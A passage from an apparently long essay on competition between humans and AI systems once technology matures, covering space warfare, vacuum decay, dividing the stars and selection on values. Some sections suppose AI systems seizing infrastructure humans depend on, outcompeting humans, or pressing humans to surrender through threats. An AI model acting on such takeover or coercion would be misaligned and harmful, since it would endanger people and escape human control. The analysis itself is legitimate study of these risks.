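where λ is the wavelength and L is the distance. For visible light, narrowing the spot to the size of Earth would take a mirror about 2 million kilometres across, which is wider than the Sun. Millidge mentions mirrors "thousands of kilometers across". A mirror 5,000 kilometres across would make a spot with a radius of about 3 million kilometres, and Earth would catch only about 1/200,000 of the beam. Even so, it would receive enough energy to destroy it in three or four minutes.

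*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, identifies this problem but overcorrects. It puts the necessary width at 10^14 to 10^15 metres, but its own formula gives roughly 10^11 metres for a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. It still agrees with Millidge that defence probably has the advantage between galaxies.

The main weakness of lasers is that the attackers have to aim with old information. They see each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a movable habitat can easily escape. Suppose it changes its velocity by 30 metres a second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, just after emitting the light that the attackers use to aim. Ignoring gravity, it could be half a light year from its expected position when the beam arrives. If the attackers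 spread all 10^35 watts over a disc with that radius, the beam would be only about as bright as sunlight on Earth.

#### Relativistic projectiles

A solid projectile can steer towards a moving target. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10^17 joules, as much as 28 megatons of TNT, so it needs no explosive.

But the distance also gives the defenders time to react. At 90% of the speed of light, a projectile would take about 2.78 million years to travel 2.5 million light years, so it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Millidge and Wiblin both give 250,000 years. At 99% of the speed of light, the delay would be only about 25,000 years. The defenders might miss the launch, though, because it could be hard to distinguish from the attacking galaxy's ordinary industry. If the first light they detected had left the slower projectile when it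 was 1,000 light years away, they would have about 110 years to respond, and if it had been one light hour away, they would have less than seven minutes.

Defenders could deflect the projectile rather than destroy it, using a laser to burn material off one side so that the recoil pushes it off course. According to the critique, this takes more than a gentle nudge. If the push came a little over an hour before impact, a billion-kilogram projectile would need a sideways speed of 25 metres a second to miss by 100 kilometres. The critique's estimate of the energy needed is about 10^20 joules. But the attackers would have used more than 10^26 joules to launch the projectile, so deflecting it would still take only about a millionth of the energy.

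Finding the projectiles could be much harder than deflecting them. They could fly cold and dark, then split near the target into many small pieces that swerve at random. The attackers could also launch enormous numbers of them, since launching 10^18 one-kilogram projectiles would take about as much energy as the lasers deliver in a second. If the projectiles arrived evenly over a million years, there would be about 32,000 a second. Millidge thinks one laser installation might deal with hundreds or thousands a second, so a few hundred installations could handle a steady stream. A sensible attacker would instead time the projectiles to arrive together and overwhelm the defences in one place.

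Millidge expects the defenders to win this contest because a fast, solid object would be conspicuous in the nearly empty space between galaxies. Defenders could place sensors far outside their own galaxy and spread clouds of dust along likely routes, which would damage incoming projectiles and make them visible. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about how well attackers could hide projectiles and defenders could find them, which can't be worked out from the energy calculation.

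#### Invasion fleets

To take territory, the attackers would eventually have to send ships that could stop. As with Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, stopping with rockets would require a large mass of fuel, and the exhaust would point towards the defenders. Millidge thinks the ships might take thousands of years to slow down in full view of the defenders, so the attackers would lose the advantage of surprise. The critique notes that a magnetic sail could slow a ship without fuel by dragging against the thin gas between galaxies. The invasion would then need fewer resources, but the sail would also give off radiation.

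The invaders would then face the defenders' established industry while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge therefore expects an invasion only after a long bombardment. Small machines might hide in the wreckage, copy themselves and eventually build lasers inside the defenders' galaxy. Those lasers would be far more dangerous than lasers in Andromeda, because their targeting information would be hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions.

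#### Dispersal and detection

Defenders can best protect themselves against lasers by dispersing. Millidge suggests that they remove hydrogen from their stars and distribute it among billions of habitats. The habitats would use the hydrogen for fusion power and change course at random. The defenders would also need sensors throughout the galaxy, spare factories in obscure orbits and enough surviving weapons to retaliate.

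A civilisation that stayed close to its stars could lose most of its industry in the first strike. Defence therefore has the advantage only if the defender starts preparing before anyone sees an attack.

Dispersal also wouldn't hide anyone. According to the critique, scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones that use the same amount of energy. An old map of that heat would be little use for aiming a laser from Andromeda, but a projectile with its own sensors could follow the heat to its source. Millidge suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but black holes bend passing light and can focus it on whatever lies behind them.

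Wiblin infers that the universe would probably become a stable patchwork, with each galaxy belonging to whoever settled it first. Attackers would lose more in a war than they could gain, and even if they strongly disliked how their neighbours lived, they might do better by negotiating. Both he and Millidge acknowledge that an attacker might value destruction for its own sake. Defence that required few resources would limit the damage but might not stop such an attack.

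### What could give attackers the advantage

The best defences may reduce a civilisation's output without adding to its spending on weapons. Dispersal could do this, because large machines in fixed places could be the most efficient way to use a star's energy, and computers can work together faster when they are close together. If dispersal reduced output by 20%, the effect on bargaining would be similar to spending a fifth of income on arms. Two rivals that both dispersed would together produce 80% of what they otherwise could. They could then jointly gain from a war that destroyed less than 20% of all future benefits, provided the winner could safely stop dispersing. Making projectiles easier to deflect would not reduce the output lost to dispersal.

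The critique also argues that Millidge's result is circular because he assumes equal opponents. That seems too strong. A million-to-one advantage in deflection could protect a civilisation from an attacker with a thousand times its resources, but only if the civilisation could still find and track everything coming towards it. Detection may depend on having sensors everywhere, and such an attacker might overwhelm them.

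In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage in space. If it doesn't, peaceful settlers would have to keep building weapons to match neighbours that wanted to invade. His caution seems right, because the detailed case for a defensive advantage is largely informal analysis that nobody can test.

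#### Destruction that nobody can defend against

Arguments for defence-dominance usually concern attackers who want to take something. An attacker who only wanted to destroy might be able to start a chain reaction, the most extreme possibility being vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, in which case a small region could drop to a lower one. If this region were large enough, it would expand at almost the speed of light, release enormous energy and destroy everything it reached, so spreading out within a galaxy would offer no protection.

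Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked physicists whether our vacuum could decay and whether technology could trigger it. On average, the 20 respondents gave a 45.6% chance that it could decay. Assuming it could, they gave an average chance of 18.8% that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay. They disagreed sharply on this second question, with eleven answering 0% and five answering 90% or more. Some sceptics argued that natural events would already have triggered decay if anything could. Other respondents thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allowed. The survey is too small to treat its averages as measurements, especially since 85 of the 105 physicists identified as having relevant expertise did not respond.

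*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 analysis, puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay at about 25%. One route requires less than a kilojoule of energy, but the attacker would have to arrange a large number of Higgs particles in an extremely precise pattern within a tiny space. Another relies on a galaxy-scale machine that might create tiny black holes, though physicists disagree about whether these would trigger decay. It seems very unlikely that anyone could trigger decay with only the solar system's resources.

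A party that triggered vacuum decay would gain no territory and would normally destroy itself, so the greater dangers are accidents, threats and groups that want destruction. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that the risk accumulates as more independent groups settle space. For example, if each of 100,000 groups had a one in a million chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one within 3,000 years would be about 95%. This calculation assumes that every group could cause the disaster and that their risks are independent, so it is more a reason to find out whether vacuum decay is feasible than a forecast. If it is, lasting security would require a way to stop every capable group from trying it.

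Other unknown physics could change the balance in either direction. Millidge excludes wormholes and faster-than-light travel, both of which could remove the delays that protect defenders. A wormhole might let an invader bring in supplies immediately, but it might also let defenders send reinforcements. The weapons Millidge considers are the best we can conceive of with today's physics, and a mature civilisation would presumably know more physics.

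### Humans and AI on one planet

Millidge thinks attack and defence would be much more evenly matched at short range, such as between neighbouring stars or between factions in the same galaxy. The table gives the age of the information an attacker would use to aim a laser, and how far a target could have moved by changing its velocity by 30 metres a second.

| Distance to target | Age of information when the laser hits | Movement of target |
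|---|---|---|
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | Half a light year |
| Nearby star, 4 light years | 8 years | 7.6 million km |
| Mars, 12.5 light minutes | 25 minutes | 45 km |
| Far side of Earth, 20,000 km | 0.13 seconds | 4 metres |

Shorter distances also make it easier to focus the beam. At four light years, a mirror less than 4 kilometres across could narrow a visible beam to the size of a planet. A single star's full output, spread over everywhere the habitat could have moved, would still be about 1,500 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. To reduce the beam to the brightness of sunlight on Earth, the habitat would have to change its velocity by about 1.2 kilometres a second, 40 times as much as in the Andromeda example.

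Humans and AI systems would begin much closer together than neighbouring stars. They may share a power grid and data centres, and AI systems may control machines that humans need to survive. An AI system that already ran the water supply could attack without crossing any distance. Carlsmith's talk mentions frail biological humans as a possible "unique vulnerability" for those who want to protect them. People need air, water and food and cannot be restored from a backup, while an AI system can store copies of itself in many places. The AI side would also be vulnerable if it still depended on a few power stations and chip factories.

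Millidge expects defence to win in cyber warfare because mature cryptography greatly favours it. Calculations support this for code-breaking. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. If checking each value required erasing one bit at room temperature, a computer running on the Sun's full output would need about 3 × 10^22 years to try them all. A quantum computer could take far fewer steps, but doubling the key's length would cancel that gain.

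Encryption doesn't help if the attacker already has the key. An AI system that manages a hospital's computers may need permission to change them, and humans can't keep it out without giving up the service it provides. They could divide permissions among several systems or keep some machines separate. These measures would make humans safer by restricting access, but they wouldn't make a shared network easy to defend.

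An advantage for defence could even work against humans, because it protects whoever already holds something. If AI systems control the power stations and the weapons, humans who try to take them back are the attackers, and the advantage belongs to the AI systems. Humans would benefit only in the places and systems they still controlled when defence became easier than attack.

Moving apart would help some people but not everyone. A projectile launched from four light years away at 90% of light speed would arrive a little over five months after the light from its launch. People in movable habitats could try to dodge it, but Earth can't. Wiblin thinks humans could almost certainly put backups of their civilisation in random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. These might prevent extinction, but billions of people on Earth would still depend on active defences or an agreement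 with the AI side.

### Contact with alien civilisations

An alien civilisation could change the balance between humans and AI long after both had stopped inventing. Hanson, Martin and colleagues estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that we could meet "grabby" aliens in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In their model, these aliens expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and prevent civilisations like ours from appearing inside it.

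The estimate starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If advanced life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is roughly proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore appear much later than humans did, around stars that last much longer than the Sun. Hanson and colleagues suggest that humans appeared early because grabby aliens will soon fill the universe and prevent later civilisations from arising. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

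We might not see aliens coming. If they set out from 200 million light years away at 90% of light speed, they would arrive only about 22 million years after the light from their departure, ignoring the expansion of the universe. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence that nobody is on the way. Millidge finds some reassurance in the fact that Earth has shown visible signs of life for hundreds of millions of years without a hostile neighbour destroying it. This is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if Earth had been destroyed, we would not be here to notice.

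The dates depend on strong assumptions. If planets around long-lived stars rarely support life, humans may not be especially early, and the puzzle largely disappears. Hanson and colleagues also assume that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. Their model has civilisations stop expanding when they meet, so it provides no evidence that the borders between them would be peaceful. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did.

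On these estimates, aliens would hardly matter to an arrangement that needed to last only a million years, but they would matter to one that needed to last billions, since contact would come long before cosmic expansion separated groups of galaxies. Mature aliens might have no better weapons than humans or AI, but they could have far more resources. They could ally with either side, and a threat from them might persuade both sides to give more authority to whoever ran the defences. If Millidge is right, aliens would find it very difficult to conquer a prepared galaxy, but they could still send a message offering one side better terms than it had under the existing arrangement.

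## Dividing a fixed stock of resources

If star systems are easy to defend, most will stay with whoever gets them first. So far, nobody owns any except our own. While unclaimed resources remain, one party can grow without taking anything from another, but that growth still shifts relative power. Suppose humans and AI systems own 50 units each and another 900 are unclaimed. If the AI systems claim all 900, humans keep their 50 units, but their share of everything owned drops from half to 5%.

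Once every resource has an owner, the frontier is closed, and one party can gain resources only if another gives some up. The frontier would close at different times in different places. Industry could fill the solar system billions of years before settlers reached the most distant galaxies, so humans and AI systems might be dividing up a full solar system while their ships still raced for distant stars.

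### The race for unclaimed stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a race to colonize space after technology has stopped improving. Ships ("seeds") land at "oases" such as stars. Each successful seed founds a colony, which builds up resources and then launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so the first seed to land in one owns it. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

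The colonists have varied values and nobody controls them all, so after enough generations the frontier is populated by the descendants of those who moved fastest. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it founds N/A new colonies on average. Suppose frontier colonies launch 1,000 seeds each and 100 survive. Some colonists could launch sooner, with fewer resources. They would have fewer descendants, but still more than one each, and those descendants would reach the next oases first. Selection for speed continues until N/A falls to 1, because any colonists who went faster than that would die out. At that point, an average of one seed per frontier colony survives, even if each colony launches a million.

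Frontier colonists would also devote enormous resources to tougher ships. If a seed faces a constant risk of destruction per light year, halving that risk can raise its chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. A colony in that position would do better with the tougher design even if each seed took several hundred thousand times as many resources to build.

In this race, humans and AI systems could stay at the frontier only by spending almost all their resources on the next launch. Slower settlers might still find something to live on, since the model allows for large unused resources behind the frontier.

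*Space races* points out that Hanson's result depends on short journeys and many generations of colonists, which give selection time to act. If one star system sent probes directly to distant galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, there would be few generations, and the launches would use a limited amount of resources. This weakens the case that evolution would force everyone to burn what they own. Waste is still possible, because two rivals in the original star system could deliberately keep raising their launch speeds to outpace each other.

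How much they would gain depends on who is allowed to own what. Suppose two parties expand in separate directions, one at 0.99 of the speed of light and the other at 0.98. The faster party's territory is larger by a factor of

(0.99/0.98)³ ≈ 1.03,

or about 3%. To get this, it has to put about 51% more energy into each kilogram of ship. It also can't gain much by going faster still, because even a ship at the speed of light would add only another 3%.

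If the parties instead race for the same stars and the first to reach each star owns it, the same small advantage in speed wins nearly everything. The faster ship reaches a star a million light years away about 10,000 years before the slower one. If the slower party leaves a century earlier, it arrives first only at stars within about 9,700 light years. An agreement on borders would therefore remove most of the reason to use up resources on speed.

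It is unclear whether anyone would make such an agreement. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) also treats the amount of waste as uncertain, because nobody knows how feasible it is to harvest most of a star's energy quickly and use it for launches.

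The race could begin within the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers how one nation might build large solar collectors in space before its rivals, for example by expanding slowly and stealthily from existing mining and manufacturing. Its energy supply could then far exceed that of Earth's whole economy, although a much more intelligent AI system on Earth might still defeat it. Differences in growth rates matter greatly at this stage. In an example from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), two economies start at the same size, and after ten years the one that grows by 150% a year is about nine times as large as the one that grows by 100% a year.

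### Whether people need growth to get along

Growth makes it easier to accept a smaller share. Suppose a group's share of income falls from 50% to 40% over ten years. If the economy grows by 3% a year, the group still ends up about 7.5% richer. If the economy doesn't grow, it ends up 20% poorer and has much more reason to resist.

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that societies become fairer, more tolerant and more democratic when most people feel they are getting ahead, and that these gains erode when people feel stuck. People judge their progress by comparing their lives with their own ten or twenty years ago, or with their parents'. So the rate of growth matters more than the level of income, and even a very rich country is at risk of losing these gains if it stagnates.

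Much of Friedman's evidence comes from American attitudes to immigrants. Agitation against them was ugly in the 1880s and 1890s, when most incomes were stagnant, and Americans became more welcoming after 1900. In the 1920s Congress passed strict quotas that discriminated against people from southern and eastern Europe, and in the 1960s it abolished them. Hostility returned in the 1980s and faded again in the late 1990s. Friedman matches these swings to how well ordinary families were doing. He treats the Great Depression as the outstanding exception, because Americans became poorer but, in his account, more generous and tolerant.

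When Friedman presented the book, a questioner pointed to two Indian states that don't fit the pattern. Gujarat had grown fast but had intense anti-Muslim feeling, while Bihar was poor and, the questioner said, had no such intolerance. Friedman agreed that economics was only one factor among several. He also predicted that if China kept growing rapidly, it would start to liberalise politically within his listeners' lifetimes. Some of them may still live to see this, but China's economy has since become several times larger without any loosening of one-party rule.

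Two reviews that share the book's title also raise doubts about the theory. Wilkinson admires the range of evidence but objects to the book's "theoretical fragility". A 2006 review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality* describes the evidence as considerable but only partly convincing, and criticizes the book for overreaching. Causation could also run the other way, since tolerant and orderly countries may grow more easily. Tokugawa Japan is a partial counterexample. It stayed at peace for more than a century after its population stopped growing, though output per person was probably still rising slowly.

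If Friedman is roughly right, technological maturity could be a hard time for humans. Their living standards might be extraordinarily high but would stop rising, perhaps for millions of years, and nobody could expect to live better than their parents. People could still get ahead individually if everyone started with little and gained more over time. But that works only if older people give things up, and they may not want to if they never age. AI systems might not care about getting ahead, so Friedman's evidence mainly concerns humans.

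### Gains that don't need growth

People can still get more of what they want from a fixed stock of resources by trading. Suppose humans and an AI side each own 50 stars with living planets and 50 without. Humans value each star with living planets at 3 and each of the others at 1. The AI side wants undisturbed raw material and values them the other way round. If humans swap all their lifeless stars for all the AI side's stars with living planets, the value of each side's holdings to that side rises from 200 to 300. Both gain 50% without inventing anything or claiming more stars.

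The gain disappears if both sides want the same thing, for example if each wants as much computing power as possible. They would still benefit from avoiding war, perhaps more than they would in a growing economy, because nobody could replace the fuel that a war used up. In Powell's model, permanent losses of this kind discourage even very patient parties from fighting over small shifts in power.

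Some exchanges would be hard to check. Forethought's nightwatchman essay describes a deal between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to produce pure happiness, which Andy values, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer that runs copies of Earl probably looks much like one that does something else. If Andy cheats, Earl may not find out for two million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. Swapping stars avoids this problem, because each side can inspect what it has received.

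### One star for humanity

Humans might not need a large share of resources to live very well. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. If 8 billion people shared the output of one Sun-like star equally, each person would have about 2,400 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. The reachable universe contains at least 10^21 stars, so AIs could leave one to humans and still have almost all of the resources.

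This would settle the dispute for people who mainly want comfort, health, travel, and room to live as they choose, since few of these improve much with a second star. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post, accepts that luxuries soon bring diminishing returns but argues that years of life may not. Living and thinking take energy, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, whom the post describes as sentenced to an earlier death.

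Such large numbers make this complaint a little hard to assess. If the same 8 billion people could store all the light the Sun will give off over the next five billion years, each person's share could power a human body for about 2 × 10^24 years. Most people probably have no clear feelings about the difference between that and a lifespan a thousand times longer. But someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible has a definite reason to want more, because twice the resources could support about twice as many happy lives.

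A small share also doesn't satisfy people who care about how much they have compared with others. Someone who wants status may feel poor with a whole planet if the neighbours own galaxies, and someone who thinks humans deserve half the universe will consider one star unfair. Safety is partly relative too, because what humans can defend depends on the resources an attacker could use against them. Owning one star also doesn't help people who object to what happens around the others. If an AI civilisation created vast numbers of suffering minds in its own territory, humans who cared about those minds would still have a dispute with it, however well they themselves lived.

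Humans also need some way to keep their star. *On owning galaxies* argues that property rights rest on force and wouldn't survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, much as the Aztecs' ownership of their gold didn't stop the Spanish from taking it. The post describes an AI system choosing between keeping the universe and giving it to humans, but omits the option of giving humans a tiny part of it, which would require far less goodwill. In a comment on the post, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests another way property might survive. If AI systems follow their developers' instructions, including instructions to obey the law, the new economy could grow out of the old one before anyone had time to replace it. Both possibilities depend on what AI systems want or what their developers manage to make them do, so neither gives humans power of their own.

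### How shares move without invention or growth

Suppose no unclaimed resources remain and two parties hold equal reserves of energy. One uses 1% of its remaining reserve every million years, and the other uses 0.5%. Neither invents, conquers or discovers anything.

| Time passed | Left to the faster spender | Left to the thriftier party | Thriftier party's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
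| 10 million years | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| 100 million years | 37% | 61% | 62% |
| 500 million years | 0.7% | 8% | 93% |
| 1 billion years | 0.004% | 0.7% | 99.4% |

The ratio between them doubles about every 138 million years. At that rate, the two parties would need about 440 million years to reach the ninefold gap that the fast-growing economies reached in ten years. But the shift has no natural end until one side holds almost everything that remains, so relative power need not settle once invention and growth are over.

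The shift may not lead to war. At its fastest, it moves about an eighth of a percentage point per million years, and the bargaining model predicts peace when power shifts slowly enough relative to how far ahead the parties plan. The declining party has also benefited from what it spent, and can cut back if it becomes worried. But cutting back may be harder for humans, because living bodies need energy constantly. An AI population could switch most of itself off for a hundred million years and restart with its reserves nearly intact.

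The parties could agree to divide the remaining reserves equally every so often, but this would reward waste. A party that burned an extra 10 units before the next division would lose only 5, and its rival would lose the other 5. Fixing each side's rate of use would work better, provided they could measure it.

Inheritance could move resources much faster. Suppose humans leave 1% of their property to AI systems in each generation, perhaps to companions or to charities that AI systems run, and nothing comes back. After 100 generations, or about 3,000 years, humans would hold about 37% of what they started with. Nobody would have broken an agreement, and each bequest might seem reasonable. Family size would also affect how resources are divided among humans. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and each owner divides their property equally among their heirs. If each owner has one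 heir in the first family and four in the second, then after ten generations an heir in the first owns about a million times as much as an heir in the second. Longer lives would slow these changes, but people born later would then depend on gifts from owners who never died.

Population growth can use up even an enormous share. If the human population grew by 1% a year, the energy available per person from a Sun-like star would fall to today's level after about 3,100 years. This growth would dilute only humans' own holdings. But if every human and AI system received an equal share, growth in one population would also take resources from the other. If the two populations were equal in size and the AI population then doubled, the human share would fall from half to a third.

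A commenter on *Contra AI 2040* objects that people could get larger shares by cloning themselves. The post's author replies that the law could count all of a person's clones as one owner. That might work for exact copies, but copies would change as they had different experiences, and somebody would have to decide when one had become a separate person.

### Who gets the stars first

Existing law offers little guidance on how to divide the stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still the basis of space law and forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, notes that governments drew up the treaty and its companion treaties when only three states had launched satellites, and that many of its terms are vague. According to GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?*, some countries take the ban to mean that extracted resources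 belong to all of humanity. Others, including the United States since 2015, Luxembourg and Japan, let companies own what they extract. If nobody agreed on another rule before ships could reach other stars, a rule made for mining companies could by default apply to much larger claims.

MacAskill's essay for Forethought compares several ways of making the first allocation. Giving ownership to whoever arrives first would preserve the advantage of the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins, and having governments auction the stars would preserve the advantage of the richest bidders. A procedure based on moral principles might avoid both results, but could still do lasting harm if the principles were wrong. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggests either getting countries to agree that the Outer Space Treaty already makes it illegal to seize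 resources in space, or designing a replacement treaty in advance. It adds that a single country or company could gain more power than the rest of the world combined by acquiring resources within the solar system alone.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a way to handle advanced AI and discusses allocation in some detail. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the team moved the material on auctions for galaxies out of the main text because they worried it would put off policymakers. *Contra AI 2040* objects to letting people sell their claims, since those who were rich before AGI could buy up other people's galaxies and keep them permanently. It compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving control with a few owners.

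The post's first remedy is to ban all transfers, including loans secured on the resources and thousand-year leases. This would stop people from selling their future by mistake, but would also block the exchange of living and lifeless stars that made both sides 50% better off. Allowing swaps of roughly equal size while banning outright sales would keep most of that benefit. Somebody would then have to judge what counts as equal, which is difficult when the parties want different things.

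Its second remedy is to allocate resources in stages. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, and decide later how to divide each further shell of the same thickness. If stars were evenly spread, the first shell beyond that region would contain seven times as many stars as the region itself, so an early mistake would affect only a small part of the total. *AI 2040* includes a similar idea, in which people receive 10% of resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. But staging gives everyone a reason to gain power before the next round. A party that did well early could use its gains to influence later decisions, and the arrangement between humans and AI would stay unsettled while large allocations remained.

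None of these schemes works if ships can take whatever they reach, as in Hanson's model. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal tries to solve this by putting a superintelligent AI system on every probe to stop its colony from seizing other people's resources or breaking agreed limits on racing. The essay suggests delaying settlement until people have thought carefully about the rules, perhaps until technology is nearly mature. Even a million years' delay would put hardly any galaxies out of reach. But the delay would need enforcing from the start, because a single group that left early could claim stars before any rules took effect.

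## Competition between value systems after growth ends

No matter who first acquires the stars, some owners will add to their holdings and others will run them down, partly because of their values. An owner who spends everything on festivals, for example, has nothing left to invest. Over time, agents whose values help them gain and keep resources own a growing share of them. This process, called selection on values, can transform the mix of values in a population even if no agent's own values change.

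Let x be the share of all resources that one group holds, and s the amount by which its yearly growth rate exceeds everyone else's. If s stays constant, the ratio of the group's holdings to everyone else's grows exponentially:

x/(1−x) = e^(st) × x₀/(1−x₀),

where x₀ is the group's share at the start and t is the time in years. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, use the same relationship to measure how fast a mutant microbe spreads. Suppose one AI system in a million cares only about expansion, and its resources grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the others'. If all of them start equally rich, this system and its copies will own half of everything after about 13,800 years and 99.9% after about 20,700.

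None of this requires invention, so selection can continue after technology stops advancing, but it should slow as growth slows. Suppose a group owns 1% of resources and its growth rate is always 10% higher than everyone else's, so that it grows by 3.3% a year when they grow by 3%. At those rates, its share reaches 14% in about 920 years. If growth depends instead on settling space at a fixed speed, everyone's growth rate falls over time, and so does the group's advantage. Starting a century into the expansion, the same rise would take about a million years. Once there is nothing left to claim, selection favours thrift, as in the example of the party that used its reserves half as fast as its rival and came to hold nearly all the remaining energy.

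### Why patient agents might keep their share

Agents with very different aims often need the same things first. A utilitarian maximizing happiness and an AI system maximizing paperclips would both begin by gathering matter and energy, and would differ only in what they eventually built. If saving everything for a million years is the best way to gain resources, both can do it, so selection favors neither.

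This reasoning is called strategy stealing, after a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, and they can't both win. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition with AI. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any strategy their competitors use, so they are at no disadvantage. Under this assumption, if humans owned 90% of all resources and AI systems with alien goals owned 10%, humans could copy those systems' plan and keep roughly 90%.

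Humans couldn't carry out such a plan themselves, so they would need AI systems that reliably worked for them. They would also need patience. An owner who invests as well as everyone else but spends 1% of their wealth on present pleasures every year falls behind by a factor of about 23,000 in a thousand years. Christiano accepts that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but thinks this may give their rivals only a one-time advantage. For example, if the owner set aside half their wealth to enjoy and left the rest invested, they would fall behind by a factor of two and no further.

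In a later essay, Christiano describes how this could separate competition from deliberation, by which he means the slow process of working out what we want and settling our disagreements. Alice and Bob could stop competing while they deliberate, but they would have to halt economic development as well as war, since either person might gain an advantage through development. He suggests that they instead let AI systems earn money, fight and protect them in the meantime. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use whatever they have won. If this works, winning depends on the quality of the AI systems and not on what Alice and Bob believe, so competition does not select for particular values.

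Christiano doubts that the separation can be complete. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to think well, but each may use the conversation to manipulate the other, and may rush to become smarter to do it better. The competition can also spoil their negotiations. While neither knows who will win, both would gladly promise to treat the loser well. But if they talk slowly and their AI systems compete quickly, the winner may be obvious before they have agreed on anything. As one possible remedy, Christiano suggests hiding the result from both of them until they reach an agreement, though he admits this is pretty weird.

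He also worries that if competition stopped punishing communities that reason badly, as it does now, they could keep vast resources forever and spend them on projects that nobody really likes. He would keep some safer kinds of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. That would bring back some selection, since people would leave the states they disliked.

### The cost of reliable successors

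Copying a rival's strategy preserves an agent's values only if its future selves and successors still share them. One critic, who sees a greater than 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely, argues that ensuring this takes work, and more for some agents than for others. An agent that cares what its successors want has to test a new design before adopting it, while one that is happy for any successor to hold power can adopt it at once.

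Even a small reduction in growth compounds over time. If two AI populations could each grow by 10% a year, but one gives up a fiftieth of that growth to test its successors, the careless population doubles in size relative to the careful one about every 350 years. Selection also works against carelessness, because an agent whose successors want something completely different has not spread its own values at all. The critic therefore expects selection to favour moderate care over perfect copying of values.

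Some reply that an AI system could keep its goals in a separate component and upgrade everything else. The critic doubts that powerful systems will have goals that can be separated this way, and today's systems don't. Others argue that a mind of any ability could in principle have any goal. That may be true, but minds with some goals may still be less likely to exist, because they may find it harder to build successors they can trust.

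The critic also speculates that recklessness is most advantageous near a frontier, whether of territory or of ideas, because there is a lot to claim there and unfamiliar designs are hard to check.

Selection between value systems may weaken at technological maturity, because no new ideas remain to be discovered. An AI population that has checked the best possible design once can keep copying it, so testing successors could take almost no effort. Rivals that test carelessly would then keep an advantage mainly where settlers were still racing for territory.

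### Strategies that good agents can't copy

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values could still lose if AI systems did all the work and served their owners reliably. His clearest example is an agent that values only expansion, which he calls a "locust". A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy wants to turn most of it into paperclips, while a locust might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wants galaxies for some other purpose could copy the locust only by destroying the galaxies they were competing for.

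Carlsmith also gives less exotic examples. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy the tactics of one that does both. An agent that cares about biological humans has to protect them, while its rivals may have nothing so fragile to protect. Some agents may not mind if their values drift and so make no effort to prevent it. Others may act sooner because they don't stop to ask whether they are making a mistake.

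These handicaps matter more if they grow with wealth. One star would be more than enough to keep humans alive and comfortable, so supporting them would take only a small share of the resources of a civilisation that owned many stars. A moral rule that lowered its growth rate by 0.1 percentage points would do far more damage, because the loss would compound for as long as growth continued. But humans could still be a serious weakness if an enemy threatened to kill them.

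Another critic of the strategy-stealing assumption uses a game to show how threats can defeat an agent with equal weapons. A and B are fighting for control of the world. Each has a button that gives its owner a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys them both. A moves first and can press, pass or surrender. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

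B cares only about winning, which is worth 3 to it. A also values its own victory at 3, but it values B's victory at 2 because it would much rather lose than see everything destroyed. If B gets a turn, it will press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 to it (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 1.2 to A (60% of 2), while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders, even though it has the same button as B and moves first. Humans who would rather leave the world to AI than to nobody could be in A's position.

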